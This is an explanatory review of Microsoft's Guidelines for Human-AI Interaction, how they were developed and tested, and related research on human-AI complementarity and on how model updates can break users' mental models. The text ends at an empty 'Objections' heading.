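# Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction and Microsoft's research on reliable human-AI teams

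## The eighteen guidelines and how they were tested

The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction are 18 short rules for designing products that use artificial intelligence, such as an email program that picks out important messages or a phone keyboard that finishes words. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft led the team of thirteen that published them in 2019. The team included Eric Horvitz, who had worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Microsoft's project page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), lists Microsoft Research, the Office product group and Aether, the company's internal advisory committee on responsible AI, as partners in the work.

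Software designers already had usability rules, but two of the best known fit AI badly. The first is consistency, which means that a control should behave the same way each time. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that many AI features are inconsistent. A keyboard suggests different words after an update to its language model, and a search engine returns different results to different people. The second rule is error prevention, but AI features routinely make errors. Much of the AI in 2018 products consisted of classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a confidence score. An email filter that sorts messages into "important" and "other" will sometimes put an important message in "other", and redesigning the interface won't prevent that. The team calls a product with AI features that users deal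 with directly an AI-infused system.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Twenty years earlier, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had set out 12 principles for software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. Its running example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. LookOut then either waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

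Horvitz chose among these by expected utility. Acting can turn out to be wanted or unwanted, and so can doing nothing, which gives four outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1. Write C for what an unwanted action costs compared with leaving the user alone, and B for what a wanted action gains compared with missing the chance. Acting beats doing nothing once the probability that the user wants it exceeds

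p* = C / (C + B).

As an invented example, suppose a wanted appointment is worth 1, a missed one 0.4, an unwanted pop-up 0.2, and leaving the user alone when they don't want an appointment 0.9. Then C is 0.7, B is 0.6, and the program should act when the probability that the user wants the appointment is above about 0.54. If the user is deep in other work and an unwanted pop-up is worth 0, the threshold rises to 0.6. The program might also be able to ask first, which is worth 0.8 if the user wants the appointment and 0.7 if not. With the original pop-up value of 0.2, it should then do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.71, and act above 0.71.

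Amershi and colleagues trace 8 of their 18 guidelines to Horvitz's principles. For example, "maintaining working memory of recent interactions" became "Remember recent interactions". They left out the principle about weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties because they wanted rules that an evaluator could check by inspecting a product's interface, and engineers settle those trade-offs inside the model.

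### The list

The team sorted the guidelines by when a user would run into them.

| When | Guideline | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Name the tasks the AI handles |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell users how often to expect mistakes |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt when it suits the user's task |
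| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Fit the display to the work at hand |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Use the manners and tone that users expect |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Keep stereotypes out of the output |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Give a quick way to call up the AI |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Give a quick way to wave it off |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | Make a wrong result easy to edit |
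| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask, offer options or do less if the goal is unclear |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Put an explanation within reach |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Keep a short-term memory the user can refer to |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Personalize from what the user does |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Avoid disruptive changes |
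| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users judge single results in passing |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how a click will alter later behavior |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the AI monitors and does |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or altered capabilities |

For example, designers who tested two navigation apps for the 2019 study left detailed remarks. One app showed sample searches in its search bar (guideline 1). It didn't indicate how accurate its estimated arrival times were, or compare them with the actual time at the end of the trip, which violated guideline 2. It remembered where the user had parked and offered a route back to the car (guideline 4), and it opened with a list of recent destinations (guideline 12). It violated guideline 11 by calling its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria.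 The other app complied by labeling its choice the fastest route in small print. One tester also found a social bias, because walkers couldn't set their own pace and the time estimates therefore assumed a healthy adult.

Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, which announced the list, warned against using it as a simple checklist. Designers would have to trade some guidelines off against others.

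### From 168 candidates to 18

The team started with 168 candidate rules from internal and outside industry sources, recent articles and the scholarly literature. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts, then removed those that seemed too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of AI ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20.

The team then tested the draft guidelines with a modified heuristic evaluation, an inexpensive usability test in which evaluators normally check an interface against a list of rules. To test the rules themselves, eleven team members each spent an hour looking for places where 13 products or features followed or broke them. They found few examples for two drafts about handing control back to a person, and the team merged both into guideline 10. It also dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in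 the beginning", which nobody could spot in an interface. Finally, it banned conjunctions so that evaluators could judge each rule clearly, which split one draft into guidelines 7, 8 and 9 and brought the total to 18.

The main study had 49 participants, mostly designers and researchers with experience of this sort of testing. The team picked ten product categories, from web search to activity trackers, and two popular products in each. Each participant looked for examples of all 18 guidelines in one product and rated each from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". When cleaning the data, the team removed 55 duplicates and 73 answers in which "does not apply" meant that the participant couldn't find an example. It reclassified 20 more as violations.

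That left 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 cases of "does not apply". Participants were looking for violations, so the count is a poor measure of how often real products go wrong. The differences between guidelines are more informative. Products often followed guidelines 1, 4 and 12. They often violated guidelines 2, 11 and 17: they tended not to show how reliable they were, explained their behavior poorly or not at all, and offered too few overall settings. Guideline 11 also had some of the fewest "does not apply" answers, which suggests that participants could nearly always imagine a useful explanation, even when the product didn't give one.

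Guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and biases, scored lowest for clarity. Participants found it hard to picture norms other than their own and disagreed about the same products. One saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, while another objected that its default voice was female, like a stereotypical secretary. Amershi and colleagues concluded that applying these two guidelines may require diverse evaluators or special training.

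The paper contradicts itself on coverage. Amershi and colleagues write that participants found at least one application or violation of every guideline in every product category. They then report no instances of guideline 10 for the two social networks and none of guideline 14 for the two activity trackers, which were the only products tested in those categories. Two gaps among 180 combinations barely weaken the claim of broad relevance, but the gap for guideline 14 suggests a weakness in the method. Judging whether a product follows "Update and adapt cautiously" requires comparing it before and after a change. An evaluator who spends about an hour with a product sees only one of the two, and one participant complained about this. The study was therefore least informative about the guideline that deals with how changes to a model disrupt users.

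In the last round, 11 experienced practitioners compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines the team had revised. They preferred the new wording for all but guideline 15. The team kept that revision anyway because it made guideline 15 easier to distinguish from guideline 17. Five of the 11 still found guidelines 1 and 2 hard to tell apart.

### What "validated" means here

Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, an article for designers, wrote that rigorous research had validated the list, explaining that the team had revised it until experts confirmed that it was clear and specific. That account is accurate, but most readers will take "validated" to mean more than that. The study measured whether practitioners could find examples of each guideline and understand its wording. Nobody compared a product that followed a guideline with one that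 didn't, so the results can't show that following the list serves users any better.

The choice of participants also limits the study. The team recruited them through mailing lists at one large software company, and the 11 final reviewers worked there too. Amershi and colleagues reply that 11 of the 49 participants were interns from universities around the world, and that company values are unlikely to affect ratings of how clear a sentence is. This seems right for clarity but is less convincing for relevance, because deciding what counts as a violation requires a view of how products ought to behave. Still, *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared Microsoft's guidelines with Google's and Apple's, and found that only Microsoft had documented how it developed and evaluated its own.

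Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) later compared following each guideline with breaking it in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran 18 experiments, one per guideline. Each participant read short descriptions of two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, which were alike except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. Half the participants read that the AI worked well most of the time, and half read that it worked well only sometimes. They rated both products on trust, quality and feelings such as control, then chose one. Two experiments failed because participants didn't notice the intended difference. In the other 16, 904 of 1,043 participants (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline.

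This is real evidence in the guidelines' favor, though weaker than the headline figure suggests. Two of the four researchers had helped write the guidelines. The participants were paid online workers, 82% of whom supported the development of AI, and they judged each product from a paragraph of text, not the weeks of experience a user would have. The comparison was also often lopsided. For seven of the guidelines (7, 8, 9, 11, 15, 17 and 18), the product that followed the guideline had something extra, such as a dismiss button, with no drawback for the reader. Unsurprisingly, between 89% and 98% chose it. For guideline 4, the other product offered a real alternative. One product defined acronyms as the user's workplace used them, and the other always showed a standard list from a dictionary. The vote was 40 to 26, with no meaningful effect on any rating. Some participants disliked having the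 software narrow their options, and some worried about privacy.

The failed test of guideline 2 may be the most useful result, because it shows that an expert inspecting an interface can judge a guideline to be met even when users miss the message. The product that followed the guideline offered "designs you might like", and the one that didn't offered "designs you will like". Of 60 attentive readers, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a hint about performance. Yet in the 2019 study, a participant had rated a similar phrase, a music app's "we think you'll like", as a clear application of guideline 2.

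Guideline 11 has a worse problem, because participants never saw an explanation. The product description only mentioned that one was available, yet all but one of the 65 preferred the product that offered it, and they trusted that product more. Higher trust doesn't help users when a product is often wrong, and Li and colleagues are concerned that people may trust a system because it has an explanation feature, regardless of the explanation's quality.

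In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) split the results for 1,016 of the participants by their answers to a questionnaire on how they approach technology, for example whether they avoid or tolerate risk. This revealed 112 patterns that the pooled figures had concealed. The questionnaire belongs to GenderMag, a method for finding interface problems that affect some kinds of users more than others, which the 2019 paper had named as one possible aid for spotting bias. In a 2026 field study, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues worked with three AI product teams that used GenderMag on their own products. The teams found 83 instances of problems specific to AI features and devised fixes for 47 of them. No study in this line has yet followed users of a working product with and without a guideline to see whether the guideline improved their work. The *Guidelines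 for Human-AI Interaction* page of Microsoft's design toolkit describes the 18 guidelines as "evidence-based", which is fair as far as users' stated preferences go.

### Generative AI and agents

Amershi and colleagues tested the list on products that rank, filter, recommend and autocomplete. In the IBM paper *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue that such guidelines apply only partly to systems that produce text, images or code. Their central concept is generative variability, meaning that the same request can yield a different result each time. This makes the "when wrong" group especially hard to apply. Anyone can recognize a misfiled email as an error, but it is much less clear whether an unexpected picture is one.

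Weisz and colleagues raise two objections. First, "Make clear what the system can do" is hard to follow when a large model has abilities its developers didn't anticipate. They advise designers to decide whether to show users abilities beyond the intended use or restrict them, which at least makes the guideline workable again. Second, they suggest that explaining why the system did something matters less when the user just wants a good result. That is true of a birthday card, but much less so of a generated summary or piece of code that someone will rely on, because the user is again weighing a recommendation.

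Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use other software as they go, strain the list in other places. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, drew up a rival list of 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. They kept the same four stages, and several of their principles are close relatives of the old guidelines. "Set accurate expectations" even rejoins guidelines 1 and 2, which had begun as a single rule in Microsoft's first draft. Other principles have no counterpart in the 2019 list:

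- The user and the agent should negotiate who is in control, and the user should be able to override the agent at any point.
- The agent should make its intentions visible, where guideline 11 offers an explanation after the fact.
- Designers should work against unhealthy dependency, for instance by removing flattery.
- The product should establish at the outset whether it is an assistant or a companion.

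Three of the researchers then rated nine agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Claude Code +0.43 and the companion app Character.ai −0.36. The principles about long-term use scored lowest, with preventing dependency at −1.22. These scores deserve some caution because the raters had helped write the principles. They also spent about an hour and a half on each agent, so they were again least able to observe how it behaved "over time." Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their underlying studies predate agents built on language models. They answer that such principles describe a relationship between a person and a machine and don't depend on how the machine works, which is plausible but untested.

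The *Agent Interaction Guidelines* (2025), a list reposted by the website Design Principles FTW, opens with the rule that an agent should always disclose that it is an agent. Amershi's team had cut nearly the same rule from its 2019 guidelines as too specific to one scenario. The team also merged two draft guidelines about handing control to a person into guideline 10 because it lacked examples, but there would be plenty now.

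The biggest mismatch is probably in guidelines 8 and 9. Easy dismissal and easy correction are enough when the AI makes a suggestion that the user can ignore, but they help little once an agent has sent an email or deleted a folder. Horvitz's threshold handles this case better than the list does. If wrongly deleting the folder has a value of 0, a wanted deletion and rightly leaving the folder alone might each have a value of 1, and leaving the user to delete it by hand might have a value of 0.95. C, the loss from a wrong deletion, is then 1, and B, the gain from a wanted one, is 0.05, so the agent should hold back unless it is at least 95% sure. The 2019 team left this calculation out because an evaluator can't see it on a screen.

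## When a person and an AI do better together than apart

Horvitz's threshold determines when a program should act for a user. Often, though, a program only recommends an answer, which a doctor, loan officer or judge then accepts or overrides. Gagan Bansal of the University of Washington and Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research studied this arrangement, which they call AI-advised decision making.

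Microsoft's researchers want a person and an AI working together to achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 85%, and the two together 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but it would make more accurate decisions by itself. There may still be legal or ethical reasons to keep the doctor in charge.

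### Learning when the AI is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued that the pair's success depends on how well the person knows the AI's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. A doctor doesn't need to know how a program works to learn that it fails for older patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's beliefs about when the program is right are called a mental model. If the mental model doesn't match the error boundary, the doctor will sometimes override good advice and sometimes accept bad advice (over-reliance).

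The team used a game called CAJA to watch people build mental models, and also used it in its experiment on model updates. Players on an imaginary assembly line decide whether each object is defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. If they accept the advice, they gain 4 cents when Marvin is right and lose 16 cents when it is wrong. They can also press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The game picks the rule for defects at random, so players can't get better at the task itself. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting all its advice earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as always pressing the button, so players can make money only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

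On average, the players did learn. For one player, Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. By about round 45 she had realized that color didn't matter, and she made far fewer mistakes after that.

Players earned more when a single combination of features covered all of Marvin's errors (red squares, say) than when there were two (red squares and small circles). They earned less when the objects had more visible features to keep track of. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend building AI with simple error boundaries. However, with the number of visible features fixed, players did better when the combination included more of them, even though a longer combination makes the boundary less simple by the team's own definition. The team attributes this to the errors becoming more specific. So players were probably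 helped by having a single, distinctive kind of failure to look out for.

Random errors were harder to learn. In versions where Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in its weak spot and never outside it, the share of players who made the best choice still rose toward 100% over the game. But that share stayed near 50% when Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the weak spot. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting advice outside the weak spot then earned an average of 1 cent per object instead of 4, so players gave up little by pressing the button every time.

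The team hired 25 online workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as spammers. Some of the discarded workers may have been trying and failing to learn the error boundary, so the results probably overstate how well people learn it, which is what the team wanted to measure. The comparisons between versions are more reliable, though they rest on an average of about 19 players per version.

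### Do explanations help?

Explanations might reveal an error boundary, because people could reject advice when the reasoning looks wrong. In earlier studies, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%.

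The team therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. It recruited 1,626 online workers, leaving about 100 in each condition after screening. The workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. In pilot tests, people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the test questions. Workers judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

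Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting on the words that had counted most toward the AI's answer. For test questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Similarly, on the other two tasks, every kind of team beat both the person and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results.

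On beer reviews and test questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. People therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out in the average.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the basic kind of explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were on book reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and became more skeptical. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the test questions. But the AI also helped less on book reviews, because it was seldom right where people struggled. An AI that matches people's accuracy adds little if both have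 trouble with the same cases, and here its advice and confidence scores improved accuracy by only 2.2% over people working alone, compared with 20.1% on the test questions.

To discourage blind agreement, the team also tested "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for only the AI's top answer when it was confident, but for its top two when it wasn't. People then agreed less often with the AI's less certain recommendations, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Explanations written by a researcher didn't help either, though people liked them better. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. In Li and colleagues' test of guideline 11, people also preferred a product that merely offered an explanation. Both results are good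 reasons not to judge explanations by whether users like them.

The study's participants were laypeople doing short tasks, so the results may not carry over to doctors. The team measured only accuracy, although some participants said the highlights helped them read faster. Everyone with AI help could see the AI's answer before forming their own, which may have encouraged them to agree with it.

### The most accurate model may not be the best partner

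Some participants had adopted a rule of their own, such as trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 85%. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out where that line should be. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. A person who solves the case without the AI is right with probability a and spends effort worth λ. If the AI's confidence p is an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, accepting its answer is worth

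p − (1 − p)β

on average, and solving the case is worth

a − (1 − a)β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ, so the person should accept if

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

For example, suppose the person is always right (a = 1), effort subtracts half a point (λ = 0.5) and a mistake subtracts one point (β = 1). The threshold is then 0.75. Two models each advise on 100 cases, with confidence scores that match how often they are right. The first is 74% confident every time, so the person never accepts its advice, solves all 100 cases at a net value of 0.5 each, and earns 50 points. The second is 95% confident on 50 cases and 50% confident on the rest. The person accepts its advice on the first 50, worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 each, and solves the others, for a total of 45 + 25 = 70 points. The second model is much more useful even though it is right only 72.5% of the time, because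 its accuracy doesn't matter on the cases the person solves anyway.

Bansal and colleagues tried to train models with this in mind. Ordinary training uses log-loss, a penalty that grows as a model puts less probability on the right answer. They replaced it with the pair's expected utility and tested the result on four real datasets: two about credit risk, one about criminal reoffending and one about deaths in hospital. Expected utility usually rose, though the model's own accuracy often fell. But the pair's realized utility, which counts each right and wrong decision, fell on all four datasets for both types of model they tried, by between 0.019 and 0.075 points per case.

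The two measures differ because expected utility depends on how confident the model is. With the values above, a correct recommendation that the person accepts has an expected utility of 0.6 at 80% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, but the realized reward is 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility by making the model more confident, without producing any more correct decisions. The team searched exhaustively through small models to check whether its training method had simply got stuck, and the mismatch remained.

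On one of the credit datasets, the model retrained for teamwork became unsure about every case. The person then had to solve them all, which scores exactly 0.5 points per case, compared with about 0.575 for the pair using the original model. The experiments were also simulated, with an imaginary person who never made mistakes and followed the threshold perfectly. The argument that accuracy and usefulness can differ is sound, but the researchers didn't find a reliable way to use it to improve results.

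Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had more success with a system that chooses when to consult a person, with a penalty for each consultation. They trained the model and its rule for consulting a person together, whereas the usual approach is to train the model first and work out the rule afterwards. If the rule is likely to send a case to a person, the model's own answer hardly affects its training score, so training concentrates on the cases the model will handle alone. They tested this on classifying galaxies and on finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, using answers that volunteers and pathologists had already given. On galaxies, joint training reduced the combined penalty for errors and consultations by an average of 39% for the simplest version of one method and about 9% for larger versions. On the cancer images, the gains for larger models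 were around 2% or less, and with only 127 images some of the differences could be chance. About 10% of these images accounted for over 68% of the pathologists' errors. Joint training cut the model's error rate on that group from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors on a group of images that pathologists almost never got wrong.

### What later studies found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Pairs did better than either partner when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Neither explanations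 nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same setup for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 90%.

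Language models have made the AI the stronger partner in many more tasks, so pairs should do worse if this pattern holds. The newest evidence mostly supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. As of October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything.

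In the new analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Bansal's team had warned about this comparison, because if the AI is better than the person, any explanation that encourages agreement will help. The result therefore may not contradict the 2021 study of explanations, although it seems to. The analysis also compares different experiments with one another, so something else about the studies with explanations could have caused the larger improvement. Pairs also did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is more promising but is also only a correlation.

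Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied what people can add to a stronger AI. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and over 420 people questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. The model got 68.9% of them right, while the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised the score to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing correctly every time could have added at most about 9 points. Confidence scores were little help in finding those questions, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

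The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Bansal's team had tried similar explanations for two answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. As in 2021, people improved mostly by adopting good advice and seldom by catching bad advice.

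Better ways of choosing between a person's answer and an AI's could still matter. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes a set of 717 questions on which unaided people scored 46.1% and the better of two AI models scored 53.4%. None of the rules for choosing between answers beat 53.4%, but a perfect rule would have reached 70.4%.

Some pairs achieve complementary performance. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model, which had advice from a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the algorithm with a person and the algorithm with the language model. The result is statistically strong across participants, but it comes from only three scenarios.

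The clearest example of people and a much stronger AI doing better together is in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid and the player puts out one burning square at a time. The AI, a game-playing network and not a language model, was far better at this than people. It rated every burning square and blocked those that scored well below its top-rated square, and the player chose from the rest. At the best setting for how many squares to block, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Players never had to decide whether to trust the AI, so they didn't need a mental model of its errors, but they also couldn't overrule it when it blocked the right square.

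## Why a more accurate update can make the team worse

Users need many cases to build a mental model of an AI, and a single update can make that model obsolete. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. High-risk patients get a place in an expensive support program. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

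Out of 1,000 patients, the old version makes mistakes on 50 and the new one on 20. But suppose the doctor had learned to catch all 50 of the old mistakes, while the 20 new ones all concern elderly patients and she misses them. The team then goes from no mistakes to 20.

### Two measures of compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal's team adapted the idea to AI. An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusts the AI. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case the old version got right. A globally compatible update is locally compatible with any mental model, so a developer with millions of users doesn't need to know what each of them believes.

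Few updates are that clean, so the researchers also defined a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the old model gets 800 right, the new one gets 850 right, and both get the same 700 right. The score is 700/800 = 0.875. Of the new model's 150 errors, 100 are on cases the old model got right.

The paper wrongly states that the score is 0 if all the new model's errors are new, and a workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), repeats the mistake. If all 150 errors were new, both models would be right on 650 cases, and the score would be 650/800, or about 0.81. The score could be 0 only if the new model failed on all 800 cases that the old one got right, which would limit its accuracy to at most 20%.

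The slip obscures a weakness in the score. Any very accurate model scores high, even if its few errors are all unfamiliar to users. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a second measure, backward error compatibility, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the example, it is 50/150, or one third. If the new model got 990 cases right and its 10 errors were all new, the compatibility score would be 0.99 and the error compatibility 0.

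### What happened to the players

Bansal's team tested the effect of updates with its assembly-line game. Each game had 150 rounds. At round 75 the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, in one of three ways:

- The error boundary stayed the same, and the AI simply made fewer errors.
- The error boundary shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors (a compatible update).
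- The error boundary moved, so the AI failed on some objects it used to get right (an incompatible update).

After the incompatible update, players did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%. After the compatible one they did better.

The harm could be large because the game paid 4 cents for accepting right advice and deducted 16 for accepting wrong advice. A player who knew the old error boundary perfectly earned 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Learning the new boundary perfectly would raise that to 3.4 cents. If she carried on as before and all the new errors fell on objects where she trusted the AI, she would earn only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. So she had 0.2 cents to gain from the update and up to 3 cents to lose. The high penalty was meant to imitate fields such as medicine, and the harm would be smaller where mistakes matter less. But relearning could take longer outside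 the game. Players saw the result of every decision at once, and their scores leveled off again as they relearned, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back.

### How compatible are ordinary updates?

The team then simulated updates on real data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. For each dataset, it trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random positive case (such as a patient who died) than to a random negative one.

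| Model type | Dataset | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Small neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The score of 0.40 looks like a better model that lost 60% of the old model's right answers. But a better AUC need not mean better accuracy. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, while accuracy and the compatibility score also depend on the cutoff above which the model predicts death. If the old model was right on a share *a* of patients, the new one is right on 0.4*a*, plus at most all of the remaining 1 − *a*. It can match the old model's accuracy only if

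0.4a + (1 − a) ≥ a,

which means that *a* is at most 0.625. So either the old model was wrong about more than a third of patients, or the update made the predictions less accurate. The published results don't show which. They are still good evidence that ordinary training does nothing to protect compatibility, though few real products start from a model trained on 200 examples.

### Training for compatibility

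Bansal and colleagues added a term to log-loss, the usual training penalty:

new loss = L + λ·D.

L is the ordinary loss. D, called dissonance, equals L on examples the old model got right and 0 on the others. The developer chooses the weight λ. Each example the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as the others, or twice as much when λ = 1.

They also tried two versions of D that pull the new model toward the old model's probabilities, either on every example or only where the old model was right. They worried that the first version would also copy the old model's mistakes.

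Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of AUC, but each further gain then reduced AUC by more. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners*, a blog post about the work, advises engineers to plot this tradeoff and choose a point on the curve. The small early losses suggest that developers can often gain some compatibility while giving up almost no AUC.

### Updates that break other software

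Srivastava and colleagues showed that an update can introduce new errors even when the data stays the same. They trained the same simple model twice on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Over 25 such pairs, accuracy averaged 70.5%, with no gain from the first model to the second. The compatibility score averaged 94.5%, meaning the second model missed about one in 18 of the cases the first had got right. Error compatibility averaged 78.3%, meaning more than a fifth of the second model's errors were new.

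They also studied updates that add a lot of sloppily labeled data, a common way to improve a model cheaply. In one test, they deliberately mislabeled some of the comedy reviews in a set of film reviews. At certain levels of mislabeling, the new model did better on both positive and negative reviews overall but worse on comedies. A developer who tracked accuracy only for positive and negative reviews would have missed the drop on comedies, but it showed up in the reviews that only the new model got wrong. At one such level, 59.5% of these were comedy reviews, up from 20% without the mislabeling.

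The researchers' main example has no human partner. A finance department scans receipts with a program that recognizes characters, then compares the company names with a blacklist of known fakes such as "Nlke", spelled with a lowercase L. The researchers trained an old recognition model on a small clean dataset and a new one on five times as much data, with 25% of the labels for easily confused characters swapped. Accuracy on single characters rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the lowercase L fell from 77% to 17%, and the chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86.4%. The new model also got much worse at the capital Z, although no Z had a wrong label.

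This demonstration shows that such failures can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often they do. The researchers mislabeled exactly the characters that the blacklist needed, and calculated the error for whole words from the accuracy for each character. The old system was also poor, since it misread "Nlke" more than half the time.

### Objections

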